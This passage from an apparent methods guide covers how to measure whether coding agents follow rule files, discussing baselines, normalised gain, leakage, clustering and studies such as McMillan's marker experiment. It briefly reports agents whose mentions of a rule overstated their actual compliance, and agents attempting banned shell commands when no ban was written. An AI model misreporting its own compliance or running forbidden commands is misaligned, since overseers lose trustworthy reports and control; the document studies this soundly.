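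Entomologists have faced the same problem. Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, criticised the practice of correcting the death rate with Abbott's formula but keeping the error estimate from before the correction. In the example above, that would give a standard error of 0.02 instead of the correct 0.52. They also found that researchers should usually divide their replications about equally between treated and untreated groups, or give the treated group slightly more. People testing agents are often tempted to do only a handful of baseline runs and spend the budget on runs with the rule, which leaves them with a poor estimate of the baseline rate used in the denominator.

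In a small baseline group, the agent may comply in every run by chance. The measured headroom is then zero and f is undefined. If the true baseline compliance rate is 95 percent, this happens in 36 percent of 20-run baselines.

### Points, shares and odds

Suppose a rule raises compliance from 90 to 98 percent in model X and from 40 to 80 percent in model Y. Which model responds more strongly to the rule?

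| Invented figures | Without the rule | With the rule | Gain in points | Share of headroom closed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 98% | 8 | 80% | 5.4 |
| Model Y | 40% | 80% | 40 | 67% | 6.0 |

Y wins by a wide margin in percentage points and X wins on the share of headroom. The odds ratio puts Y slightly ahead. (The odds are the number of compliant cases per violation. They rise from 9 to 49 for X, and from two thirds to 4 for Y.)

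Percentage points are the right scale for a team deciding whether a line belongs in the file. In this example, the rule produces 40 more compliant outputs per 100 opportunities with Y and only 8 more with X. The share of headroom is the right scale for a researcher who wants to know how often the rule works when the agent would otherwise break it, subject to the no-harm assumption and the error just described.

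The case for odds ratios is based on how language models choose words. A model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If a rule raised the score of `load_config` over `loadConfig` by a fixed amount, the odds ratio between these two choices would be the same at every baseline. If a rule moves compliance from 50 to 84 percent, f is 0.68 and the odds ratio is 5.25, but holding each constant gives different predictions at other baselines. At a baseline of 10 percent, a constant f predicts 71 percent compliance and a constant odds ratio predicts 37. At a baseline of 95 percent, the predictions are 98.4 and 99.0, and a researcher would need more than 5,000 runs per group to tell them apart. Data from near the ceiling therefore can't show which measure stays constant. The odds ratio also has no finite value when the baseline is exactly zero, as it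 was for McMillan's marker.

The choice of scale changes rankings in real data too. In Yang and colleagues' disclosure results, GPT-5.3-Codex gained the most points from the quoted rule, followed by Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Measured as a share of headroom, the gain was 63 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 60 percent for GPT-5.5 and 52 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. With about 30 runs per cell, these shares have standard errors of 11 points or more, so neither ranking is secure.

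Physics teachers have argued over the same correction for decades. In *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, Hake (1998) compared test scores before and after 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students. He divided each course's average gain by the largest gain it could have made, a measure he called the normalised gain. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) recount in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d* that Hake preferred this measure because it was uncorrelated with students' starting scores in his data, so classes that began at different levels seemed comparable.

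Later studies did not support this. Nissen and colleagues compared the normalised gain with a measure based on the spread of scores, using data from 4,551 students in 89 courses, and concluded that the normalised gain favours groups that start high. They also cite earlier work that found a bias in the opposite direction. Dividing by the headroom removes one obvious effect of the baseline, but the result may still depend on it.

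The measured effect also depends on when the averaging is done. According to *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014), teachers either average the scores first and then calculate one normalised gain, or calculate a gain for each student and average those, and the results can differ quite a bit in small classes. Tests of rules have the same problem. If compliance rises from 98 to 99 percent on one task and from 0 to 20 percent on another, the gains are 50 and 20 percent of the available headroom, which average 35 percent. Averaging the compliance rates first gives 21 percent. The 35 percent figure gives half the weight to a task with 2 points of headroom, where the share gained is mostly noise.

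### Normalised gain in SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies Hake's measure to agents. A Skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that an agent can open when a task calls for it. Li and colleagues ran 87 tasks in eight domains with and without expert-written Skills, three times each, in 18 combinations of model and harness. They measured whether the agent solved the task, not whether it followed a rule, but the arithmetic is the same.

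Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, a gain of 16.6 percentage points and a normalised gain of 25.5 percent. (Older citations, such as the one in *SoK* (2026), give a rise from 24.3 to 40.6 percent because they refer to an earlier version with seven combinations.) Li and colleagues interpret the two gains together to avoid ceiling artefacts.

Two models in their results closely match models X and Y. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.5 went from 51.5 to 67.3 percent and MiniMax M2.7 from 18.1 to 34.9. MiniMax gained slightly more in points, 16.8 against 15.8, but GPT-5.5 closed 32.6 percent of its headroom and MiniMax only 20.5. Li and colleagues publish no error bars for normalised gains. If the 261 runs behind each pass rate are independent, the standard errors of these two shares are roughly 7 and 4 points, so even this 12-point gap could be due to chance.

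Skills added 11.6 points in software engineering, the second-smallest gain of the eight domains. The gain was 9.7 points in mathematics and operations research and 28.8 in natural science. Li and colleagues suggest that Skills add less where a model's training has already covered the material well, which fits what Gloaguen and colleagues suspected about Python.

The averages don't support a ceiling effect as the explanation for software's relatively small gain. Without Skills, agents solved 37.6 percent of the software tasks, which left 62 points of headroom, and natural science started higher, at 42.0 percent. Dividing each domain's gain by its headroom only moves software from second-lowest to third-lowest. Software closes about 19 percent of its headroom, and natural science closes about 50 percent. A moderate average can still hide a ceiling on individual tasks if agents always solve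 some and never solve others, because Skills have little room to improve results on the tasks already solved. With 16 software tasks, one or two unusual ones could also change the figure substantially.

The benchmark's average gain of 16.6 points is a poor guide to what a typical line in AGENTS.md adds, because of how Li and colleagues selected the tasks. They rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks on which the two conditions gave no measurable difference. That is sensible for a test of Skills, but it removes most of the cases that correspond to aligned rules.

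SkillsBench also gives some reason to doubt the no-harm assumption. Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or 4 runs out of 54, so chance could explain any one of these falls. But Li and colleagues compared transcripts of runs with and without Skills and found a plausible mechanism in some of them, where the Skill's recipe replaced a better approach that the agent would have taken by itself. If a rule file does the same, its net effect understates how often the text helped.

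### Null results near the ceiling

Suppose an agent follows the rule in 95 of 100 runs without the instruction and in 95 of 100 runs with the instruction. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, using Newcombe's Wilson-based method, runs from about −7 to +7 percentage points.

This result makes it unlikely that the rule lowers compliance by more than 7 points, and a baseline of 95 percent left plenty of room for a fall. It doesn't rule out any possible gain, because compliance could have risen by only about 5 points.

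The team can still conclude that the line has little effect on compliance in this repository with this model, and that removing it today would probably reduce compliance very little. The high baseline already supports this, and the runs with the rule add hardly any evidence. But the results don't show that the agent ignores the rule.

A study that measures code defects can also hit a ceiling if runs without the rule file already have none. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found no real defects of the kinds he checked for, with or without a rule file, so all 56 matched pairs tied. He rightly calls the result inconclusive rather than proof that the file has no effect.

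A null result is much more informative when the baseline is low. Yang and colleagues' verification figures include one null result at a high baseline and one at a low baseline. GPT-5.5 ran the checks in 92 percent of runs without the quoted rule. If that means 23 of 25 runs, even a perfect 25 of 25 with the rule would have given p = 0.49, so the experiment could not have detected any benefit. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 4 percent without the quoted rule to 8 percent with it, or from 1 run to 2 if both groups had 25. The interval for that difference runs from about −13 to +21 percentage points, while the rule could have added up to 96. Twenty-five runs per group were therefore enough to show that quoting the rule fell far short of making GPT-5.3-Codex run the checks reliably.

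## What must stay the same when the rule is taken out?

Every formula for the effect of a rule uses the no-instruction baseline, so any error in the baseline causes an error in the result. Researchers need to build the baseline as carefully as the runs with the rule. They have to decide exactly what to take out, then keep everything else the same, including the model version, the harness, the tasks and the state of the repository.

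### Ways to build the baseline

A researcher can take a rule out in at least three ways, and they answer different questions.

| Baseline | What differs from the runs with the rule | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No rule file | All the rules, and the presence of a file | The joint effect of the whole file |
| Same file without the one rule | The rule, the file's length, and any numbering or cross-references | What the rule adds to the other rules |
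| Same file with neutral text of equal length in place of the rule | The content of the rule | The effect of that content, given the other rules |

Deleting the whole file is the simplest method. Gloaguen and colleagues used it for their runs without context, and McMillan used it for his zero baseline. It helps a team decide whether to have a file at all, but it doesn't show which rule caused the result. A file's presence can also change what an agent does, whatever the file contains. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 mini spent extra steps searching for the context file and rereading it, although the harness had already put the text in the prompt. It did this only when there was a file.

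In an ablation, researchers delete a single rule and leave the rest of the file unchanged. This suits a team that is thinking of cutting one line, but the result depends on what else is in the file. If two lines contain the same instruction, deleting one may not change the agent's behavior, even if deleting both could change it a lot.

Replacing the rule with neutral text preserves the file's length, layout and numbering. The neutral text could be a true sentence about the project that is unrelated to the measured behaviour, such as where the logo files are.

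The choice between these baselines hardly matters for the `# @tracked` comment, because no other text would lead an agent to write it, but it could matter a great deal for "run the tests before you finish". Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with a context file ran more tests and searched and read more files. Some of the files recommended testing, so a comparison against a baseline with no file can't show whether the extra testing came from that recommendation or from having a file at all.

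Experiments also need to control how the text reaches the model. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three conditions on real tasks from three Python repositories: no context, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, and a set of notes that the agent could open when needed. He removed AGENTS.md from the working folder in all three, so agents in the no-context runs couldn't find it on disk, and agents that already had the text couldn't read it again.

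### Does the content of the rules matter?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, collected 679 rule files from GitHub to test how much their content matters. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of 500 real GitHub issues, and swapped the CLAUDE.md file before each run. They measured whether the agent's change passed the project's tests, not whether it followed the rules. The table shows one run per task in each condition. "Gained" and "lost" count the tasks whose outcome differed from the baseline.

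| Rule file | Tasks solved, of 58 | Gained | Lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 (50.0%) | | | |
| Three random community files | 37 (63.8%) | 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Curated rules, written by hand | 37 (63.8%) | 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Popular community rules | 35 (60.3%) | 18 | 12 | 0.36 |
| Rules for the wrong domain | 34 (58.6%) | 15 | 10 | 0.42 |
| Rules for the right domain | 33 (56.9%) | 11 | 7 | 0.48 |
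| Popular rules, sentences shuffled | 33 (56.9%) | 13 | 9 | 0.52 |
| CLAUDE.md files in their original format only | 33 (56.9%) | 15 | 11 | 0.56 |

Random rules raised task success by 13.8 points, as much as curated ones did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any structured set of instructions prompts the agent to work more carefully, and that the content matters far less. If they are right, comparing a rules file with no file mixes the effect of the rules' content with the effect of having any rules at all. A team that tested only the curated file against no file would have attributed the whole 13.8 points to the file's advice.

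The evidence for this effect is weaker than the table suggests. No single comparison is statistically significant, so Zhang and colleagues rely on all seven files beating the baseline, which gives p = 0.008 in a sign test. That test requires independent results, but all seven comparisons share the same 58 baseline runs. If the agent happened to do badly in those runs, all seven files would look good by comparison.

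This may well be what happened. In another experiment in the same paper, the agent solved 60.3 percent of the same 58 tasks with no rules. The seven rule files averaged 59.6 percent, so against that baseline the average gain disappears. (Zhang and colleagues describe the higher figure as an average over three sets of runs, although their count of conditions leaves room for only one.)

None of the files is neutral text, either. A random community file still contains real rules, some presumably useful, and shuffling sentences leaves each one intact. Zhang and colleagues propose a sharper test with a minimal file, such as one general sentence about best practices. For now, a careful design should allow for the possibility that the mere presence of a file has an effect.

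### Selecting tasks that have headroom

In pilot runs, Zhang and colleagues' agent always solved 47 percent of the benchmark's tasks and never solved 27 percent, with or without rules. Running such tasks adds cost but gives almost no information about whether rules help. The researchers therefore ran all 500 tasks three times without rules and kept the 58 "discriminative" tasks that the agent solved once or twice. They left room for rules to improve the results by selecting tasks rather than rules. A study of compliance could do the same by keeping tasks on which agents satisfy the rule about half the time.

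Khatri's results illustrate the problem this selection is meant to solve. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 runs (53 percent) without context and 25 of 45 with the full AGENTS.md. On most tasks, the agent passed every run or failed every run in all conditions, which left less headroom than the 53 percent baseline suggests. He says this pattern made his omnibus test's p-value of 1.00 close to mechanical.

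Selecting tasks can also bias the results. The random files produced a net gain of 8 tasks, which is 13.8 percent of the 58 selected tasks but only 1.6 percent of all 500 if rules make no difference on the other 442. Zhang and colleagues report that rules did no harm on those other tasks, but the screening runs they describe included no rules, so this claim seems to rest on the pilot. The selection also leaves out tasks that the agent always solves, where a harmful rule has the most room to lower the success rate.

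Three screening runs give a poor estimate of a task's true success rate. A task that the agent solves 95 percent of the time has a 14 percent chance of being solved only once or twice in three attempts. If the researcher selects the task because of that result, its success rate in later runs will return to about 95 percent, with or without a rule. Anyone who reused the screening runs as the baseline would mistake this regression to the mean for an effect of the rule. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by running a new baseline on the selected tasks.

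Tasks selected for one agent may not suit another. Of the 15 tasks that Khatri gave to both Claude Code and Codex, 6 were borderline for exactly one of them. On one task from pdm, a Python package manager, Claude Code passed all nine runs and Codex passed six. Khatri had screened 84 candidate tasks on Codex alone, with one run in each of the three context conditions. It is safer to screen on baseline runs alone, because including runs with the file tends to select tasks on which the conditions happened to differ.

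### Deleting one rule may affect the others

Researchers who run an ablation assume that removing a rule changes only the behaviour it covers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, found signs that this assumption can fail. They had models write network software in Claude Code from specifications, then attacked the finished programs. One program had to reassemble internet packets from fragments, and its specification stated seven security rules that together covered nine attacks.

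The researchers deleted one of two rules. The overlap rule requires the program to drop a packet whose fragments overlap. The first-fragment rule requires the first fragment to contain the transport header, which includes the port numbers that a firewall checks. Fourteen models then wrote the program again, three times per version, and the table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Specification | Overlap attacks | First-fragment attack | All nine attacks |
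|---|---|---|---|
| All seven rules | 0 of 84 | 3 of 42 | 9 of 378 (2%) |
| Overlap rule deleted | 4 of 76 | 6 of 39 | 21 of 349 (6%) |
| First-fragment rule deleted | 2 of 78 | 6 of 39 | 18 of 351 (5%) |

Deleting the overlap rule let some overlap attacks through, as one would expect. But it also raised the success of the first-fragment attack by the same amount as deleting the first-fragment rule did. Across all nine attacks, the increase in success has a p-value of 0.015 with the overlap rule deleted and 0.076 with the first-fragment rule deleted.

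Those totals include the attacks that the deleted rule covered. Excluding those attacks, successful attacks rose from 9 of 294 to 17 of 273 when the overlap rule was missing, and from 6 of 336 to 12 of 312 when the first-fragment rule was missing. Fisher's exact test gives p-values of roughly 0.11 and 0.15. These p-values are probably too small, since several attacks on one program aren't independent tests. Li and colleagues note that their deletion results aren't significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran, and they present the spread to other checks as an observation they can't explain.

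Adding a rule had a much more local effect. The specification for a DNS resolver, a program that looks up internet addresses, didn't mention a defence called 0x20, which randomises the capital letters in each query and rejects any reply that doesn't repeat them exactly. After Li and colleagues added a paragraph requiring it, the attack it guards against succeeded in 13 of 38 tries, down from 42 of 42. The success rate of an attack on a different check hardly changed, going from 10 of 41 tries to 9 of 38.

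An ablation that removes one rule should measure compliance with every rule, both with and without the removed rule in the prompt. If compliance with the remaining rules also falls, the removed rule's content alone does not explain the drop in overall performance. Testing a version that replaces the rule with neutral text would help to show whether the shorter list was responsible.

A rule's effect can also depend on which other rules are present. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, on 35 tasks, a rule on its own lowered task success from 71.4 to 54.3 percent. Adding the same rule to a file that already contained a particular second rule raised success from 65.7 to 71.4 percent. Chance may account for much of this, since the no-rule baseline for these 35 tasks varied between 68.6 and 74.3 percent across sets of runs.

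*Guardrails Beat Guidance* takes its title from an ablation of 18 curated rules on the same 35 tasks. Deleting "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered performance by 20 points (p = 0.016). The three rules whose deletion lowered performance by more than 5 points were all prohibitions, while the four whose deletion raised it by more than 5 points were all positive instructions, such as one to follow the existing code style. This is weak evidence for writing only prohibitions. With 18 rules tested, chance can easily produce one p-value of 0.016, and the contrast between the two groups is no longer significant if the threshold is 7 or 10 points instead of 5.

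Zhang and colleagues also added each of the 18 rules on its own to 17 tasks that the agent had seemed to solve reliably. With 14 of the rules, the agent failed at least two tasks. But it also failed two of the 17 when it tried them again with no rules, so we should expect two failures even with a rule that does nothing.

### Leakage

A baseline leaks if the agent can still get the rule from another source. This may have happened in the deletion experiment, where the agents received both the specification and a protocol note listing the security properties for packet reassembly. Li and colleagues describe editing the specification and its preamble, but don't mention editing the note. If the deleted rule was still in the note, the agents could still read it, which could explain why so few overlap attacks succeeded.

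Whether to remove such duplicates depends on the question, but either way the experimenter needs to know where they are. A team deciding whether to keep a line in its own file should leave its linter and documentation in place for both conditions, because they will still be there afterwards. A researcher studying how the rule's text affects the model should remove the duplicates from both conditions.

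- Linter and formatter settings: run the tools on a file that breaks the rule and see whether they complain or rewrite it.
- Tests: run them on a correct solution that breaks the rule. If any fail, the tests enforce the rule.
- Existing and example code: count how often it satisfies the rule, especially in the files closest to the task.
- Documentation and other instruction files: search the README, the contributor guide, any global rule file on the machine and any notes the agent saved in earlier sessions.
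- The task prompt: look for the rule itself and for general requests such as "follow the existing conventions".
- Version history: check whether old commits contain the rule file or later ones contain the solution. Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the history on their new benchmark, and Khatri removed all commits made after the starting point.
- The harness: read the tool descriptions as well as the system prompt.

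It is easy to underestimate how many instructions the harness contains. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the instructions built into coding agents, found that tool definitions took up 77.4 percent of a captured Claude Code request and the system prompt only 13 percent. Many of the tool descriptions contain instructions about behaviour, and one is longer than all of Claude Code's ordinary instruction text.

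Earlier runs can also leak the rule into the baseline, because an agent may copy the pattern from code that a previous agent wrote under the rule and left behind. McMillan reset the repository to the same commit before every run and recorded a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each configuration file. A useful last check is to save everything the model received in the baseline runs and search it for the rule's key words.

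### Runs that produce nothing to score

Even a baseline without leaks can mislead if the two conditions produce scorable code at different rates. In McMillan's study, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes replied with a clarifying question. The harness allowed no answer, so the run ended without code. The model produced code in 82 of 100 runs with a rule file and in 30 of 50 without one. That difference is itself an effect of the file and is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01).

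It also changes which runs the compliance rate describes. Of the 38 runs without code, 36 were on two of the five tasks: adding a login system and refactoring a sidebar. McMillan ran each task ten times per condition, so those two tasks accounted for at most 2 of the 30 baseline runs with code, compared with at least 22 of the 82 runs with both a file and code.

This did not undermine McMillan's main result, because the marker's baseline was zero on every task. With an ordinary rule, it could make the rule appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose agents satisfy the rule in 95 percent of runs on the three other tasks and 55 percent on these two, whether or not they are given it. With 2 of the 30 baseline runs and 22 of the 82 runs with the file coming from the two harder tasks, compliance would be 92 percent in the baseline and 84 percent with the file. The rule would appear to lower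 compliance by 8 points.

Researchers can avoid losing runs to clarifying questions by having the harness give the same fixed answer in both conditions. If runs still go missing, including through crashes or timeouts, they can compare compliance within each task and report the share of runs that produced code next to the compliance rate. In the 0x20 experiment, one model wrote a program on every attempt under the original specification but timed out on all three attempts under the revised one, so only the original condition had programs from that model to compare.

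### Prohibitions need a temptation

An agent that never attempts a forbidden action always complies with the ban, with or without the rule. Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, ran GitHub's Copilot CLI on two tasks in a real repository, five times with a twelve-line AGENTS.md and five times without. No run in either condition touched the protected install script or build configuration. This result does not show whether the prohibition would stop an agent that had a reason to edit those files.

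To measure the effect of a ban, the task has to make the forbidden action the natural thing to do. *CLAUDE.md Under Test*, a book self-published on Leanpub, reports 39 trials of Claude Code on tasks of this kind. Without a written ban, the agent attempted the banned command in all 17 trials. With the ban in CLAUDE.md, it attempted the command in none of 22. The baseline left as much room for improvement as possible, so the result is strong evidence that the ban worked in these tasks.

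A hook recorded every shell command before it ran, in every condition. Researchers who looked only at the finished repository would miss attempts that failed or that a safeguard blocked, and if they recorded attempts only in the runs with the rule, they would have no baseline. The hook must also show the agent no messages, because an error that mentions the ban would reveal it. And it should check for the forbidden result as well as the command, since an agent can delete a file with a Python script as easily as with `rm`.

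The book's evidence covers only one version of Claude Code and two families of tasks, and 0 violations out of 22 is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 15 percent. The author sells hooks that block dangerous commands, and the marketing had claimed that agents skip written rules, so the finding goes against the author's commercial interest.

Counting attempts is also useful for milder restrictions. One AGENTS.md in Khatri's study includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it. The warning is a plausible cause, but Khatri found the pattern after the fact on a few tasks, and he had removed the whole file, not just the warning.

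### A protocol for the baseline

1. Fix the build. Record the exact model, harness version, settings and repository commit, and prevent automatic updates. McMillan kept each version of Claude Code in an isolated installation for this reason.

2. Set an upper limit on p₀ before running anything. If the smallest effect worth detecting is 20 points, the baseline can't be above 80 percent. A lower limit makes the later comparison cheaper, for the reasons that the sample-size formula gives.

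3. Pilot the baseline on that build, with the real tasks and without the rule. Asking the model what it would do is no substitute. In Li and colleagues' study, 13 of 14 models named the 0x20 defence when asked which checks a DNS resolver needs, yet none of the 42 programs had it until the specification required it.

4. Run each task several times. When Griffiths compared single runs on the harder task, the one with AGENTS.md looked 44 percent slower and 41 percent more expensive. With five runs per condition, the medians favoured AGENTS.md by 9 to 10 percent.

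5. Compare the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval, not with the measured rate. With 20 independent runs and a limit of 80 percent, a rule passes if at most 12 runs satisfy it, because Wilson's interval for 12 of 20 ends at 78 percent. For 13 of 20, it ends at 82 percent.

6. Read the pilot's logs. Search them for leaks, count the runs that produced nothing to score and, for each prohibition, confirm that the agent attempted the forbidden action.

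7. Replace the rules that fail the limit, or score them separately, as Huang and colleagues do with rules that go against the default. Pilot any new rule in the same way. Then freeze the rules, along with their wording, the tasks, the checker and the planned analysis, and keep a list of every rule that was tried and dropped.

8. Run a new baseline alongside the runs with the rule, in random order, and calculate the effect from these runs only. Rules chosen for a low pilot baseline will tend to have a higher one the second time, just as selected tasks do. If the new baseline comes out above the limit, report it and keep the rule in the results, because dropping rules at this stage would let the outcome decide which ones count.

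## What do arbitrary rules show?

A team that pilots its rules may find that agents already follow most of them too often for a test to show much effect. The simplest remedy is to invent a rule that no agent would satisfy by accident. McMillan's `// @tracked` comment rule is one example, and his study gives unusually clear evidence that text in a rule file changes what a coding agent writes.

### What makes a marker a good test rule

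McMillan lists five properties that make the marker suitable. It is either present or absent, so a script can check for it. Agents never write it by default, which leaves 100 points of headroom. It applies to every coding task in his study, so any session that produces code has at least one place where the marker belongs. Each function is a separate observation, so a long session yields 15 or more, and a researcher can see where in the session the agent omits the marker. The rule is also so simple that agents are unlikely to break it because they misunderstood it.

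The rule "Write helpful error messages" lacks at least three of these properties. Judging whether an agent followed it takes taste, agents often follow it unprompted, and many tasks involve no error messages.

It also helps that the marker does no harm. After controlling for the task, McMillan found no detectable relation between compliance and the share of the project's tests that passed. He also told the agents that an internal audit system required the comment. Without that reason, an instruction to add a meaningless comment might look like a mistake in the file.

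The claim about simplicity is slightly overstated, because the rule covers modified functions as well as new ones. An agent could reasonably decide that changing one word inside a function doesn't need a new comment.

### The experiment

McMillan's main repository was a TypeScript starter project for websites. There he ran 50 Claude Code sessions in each of 24 conditions, ten for each of five tasks, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Smaller blocks with a second repository and two other models brought the total to 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions.

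After each session, a script parsed the changed files into syntax trees, which represent a program's structure, and checked each new or modified function for the marker comment. A plain text search could have counted the comments without identifying the functions that lacked one.

| Repository and model | Without a rule file | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starter project, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 524 functions | 67.7% |
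| Umami (a larger analytics application), Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 338 | 56.7% |
| Starter project, Opus 4.6 | 0 of 544 | 54.9% |
| Starter project, Opus 4.7 | 0 of 263 | 82.0% |

The right-hand column comes from one reference condition, a 250-line CLAUDE.md with the rule on line 2. Because the baseline is zero in every row, each compliance rate is also the instruction effect. With a snake_case rule, all four rates would probably have been close to 100 percent, and nobody could have seen that the effect of the same text differs between repositories and perhaps between models. (Opus 4.7 ran in a newer version of Claude Code that turns on adaptive thinking by default, so its higher rate may not be due to the model.)

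Agents mentioned the instruction in only 112 of the 1,150 main sessions that had a rule file. In those 112 sessions, 28 percent of functions still lacked the comment, which is another reason not to rely on what an agent reports about its own compliance.

### Four variables that made no detectable difference

The study's main purpose was to learn whether the structure of a rule file matters. McMillan varied the file's length, the rule's position in it, the number of instruction files and whether a second file contained a contradicting rule. The contradicting rule prohibited non-documentation comments inside function bodies.

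| Variable | Levels | Compliance rates | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | 0.16 |
| Position in a 250-line file | line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | 0.83 |
| Instruction files | CLAUDE.md; plus AGENTS.md; plus two more in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | 0.19 |
| Contradicting rule | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% | 0.76 |

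He also tested three pairs of variables for combined effects and found none.

A ceiling can't explain these results. All the rates are between 60 and 68 percent, so a better file could have raised compliance by more than 30 points and a worse one could have lowered it by 60.

Even with headroom, a study can be too small to detect an effect, so a null result alone isn't evidence of no effect. McMillan therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data favour no effect over some effect by about ten to one for file length (a Bayes factor of 0.096) and about nineteen to one for the contradicting rule (0.053). These ratios depend on the effect size expected in advance, but they stayed above four to one under every assumption he tried. The calculation for length tests for a steady trend, so it is weaker evidence against a rise followed by a fall,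 which is the pattern the four rates happen to follow.

Position and number of files have no such support. McMillan's claim that his design rules out effects larger than about 6 points for these two variables seems too strong. Six points is the margin of error around each difference, and the largest differences he observed were also about 6 points. The interval for the difference between the first line and the last therefore runs from roughly −12 to 0, so a loss of 10 points from putting the rule at the bottom of the file remains possible.

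### Differences between tasks and within sessions

The choice of task mattered far more than the structure of the file.

| Task | Functions per session | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add a health-check endpoint | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Add a button component | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Refactor a sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |

The sidebar and the dashboard have similar numbers of functions, but their rates differ by 26.2 points. The sidebar is the only task that consists mainly of changing existing code, but McMillan declines to conclude that agents fail to follow rules more often when they edit code than when they write it. This is only one pair of tasks, and they could differ in many other ways.

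*ContextCov* (2026), which turns rule files into automatic checks, separates violations in which the agent doesn't attend to a rule from those in which it puts the local code style, or finishing quickly, ahead of the rule. Inattention is the more natural explanation for most of the omissions, because no other convention conflicts with adding a marker. But the functions around the sidebar code all lacked the marker, and Zhu and colleagues found that agents copy nearby code. Even an arbitrary rule may therefore compete with a local pattern, since the agent has just read code without the marker.

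McMillan noticed a decline within sessions only while analysing the data, so he presents it as a finding for others to replicate. On average, each function an agent wrote had 5.6 percent lower odds of carrying the marker than the one before. An agent that started with an 80 percent chance of including the marker would have about a 63 percent chance 15 functions later.

Tasks differed widely from the average. The odds of compliance fell by about 17 percent per function on the dashboard and 4.5 percent on the sidebar, and showed no steady trend on the login system. In long sessions, compliance rose again among the last functions, mostly because agents tended to write page and layout files then, and those had high rates throughout. In the dashboard's component files, compliance fell from 98 percent among the first three functions to 14 percent from the sixteenth onwards.

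Agents left the marker out of at least one function in 756 of the 1,150 sessions. Judging by the task table, at most 82 of these sessions were on the two small tasks, so at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks, or 98 percent, had an omission. After an omission, agents still marked 55 percent of later functions, so they hadn't simply given up on the rule. Longer sessions thus usually ended in partial compliance, and a researcher who recorded only whether each session was perfect would have reported about 2 percent compliance on the larger tasks.

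### How clean is the zero?

McMillan gives an upper limit of 0.73 percent for the true baseline in the main repository. This is the upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval for 0 of 524 functions, and it assumes that the functions are independent. But they came from only 50 sessions, and an agent that adopted the marker once would probably have repeated it throughout the session.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives Kish's formula for it:

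design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

where m is the average number of observations per group and ρ measures how alike the observations in a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The baseline has about 10.5 functions per session. With ρ at 1, the design effect is 10.5 and the 524 functions are worth 50 independent observations. Nobody can estimate ρ from a baseline without a single marker, because the data contain no variation, so it is safest to assume the worst and count sessions.

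| What counts as one observation | Main baseline | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| A function | 0 of 524 | 0.73% |
| A session | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| A task | 0 of 5 | 43% |

Counting sessions raises the limit tenfold but hardly affects the conclusion, because under the same pessimistic assumption the interval for the 67.7 percent rate is about 54 to 79 percent, still far above 7 percent. Pooling all four baselines gives 0 of 178 sessions that produced code, with an upper limit of 2.1 percent.

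The last row of the table is about generalising to tasks that McMillan didn't run. Five tasks are too few to show statistically that no task would ever prompt the marker comment. The better reason to believe that none would is that the comment has no function in the code.

Clustering matters much more when comparing two middling rates. McMillan reports that Opus 4.6 complied less often than Sonnet 4.6 (54.9 versus 67.7 percent, p < 0.0001). That test also treats functions as independent. If the functions in each session were all alike, the same gap would have a p-value of about 0.19. The correct p-value is somewhere between the two, so the difference between the models is less certain than it looks.

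Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that allowing for grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text. His remedy is to calculate the standard error from whole groups. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, similarly resamples whole groups instead of single observations. McMillan's main tests of file structure also allow for clustering, since his model has a separate term for each session. In simulations with that model, the study had at least 98 percent power to detect a 15-point effect of any of the four variables. For a 10-point effect, the power was 99 percent for position and for the contradicting rule, 82 percent for the number of files and 70 percent for length.

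### One marker in four wordings

McMillan used only one wording of the rule. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of wording in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, using the same marker in Python. They used 86 tasks from Gloaguen and colleagues' CTXBENCH and added one line to the end of each repository's rule file, requiring `# @tracked` directly below the `def` line of every function the agent added or modified.

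They wrote the rule as a direct order, an order with a reason (a code-audit system, as in McMillan's study), a conditional ("If you add or modify a Python function") and a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without the comment"). Four pairs of harness and model ran each task three times per wording, for about 4,100 sessions in all.

| Model and harness | Direct order | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
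|---|---|---|---|---|
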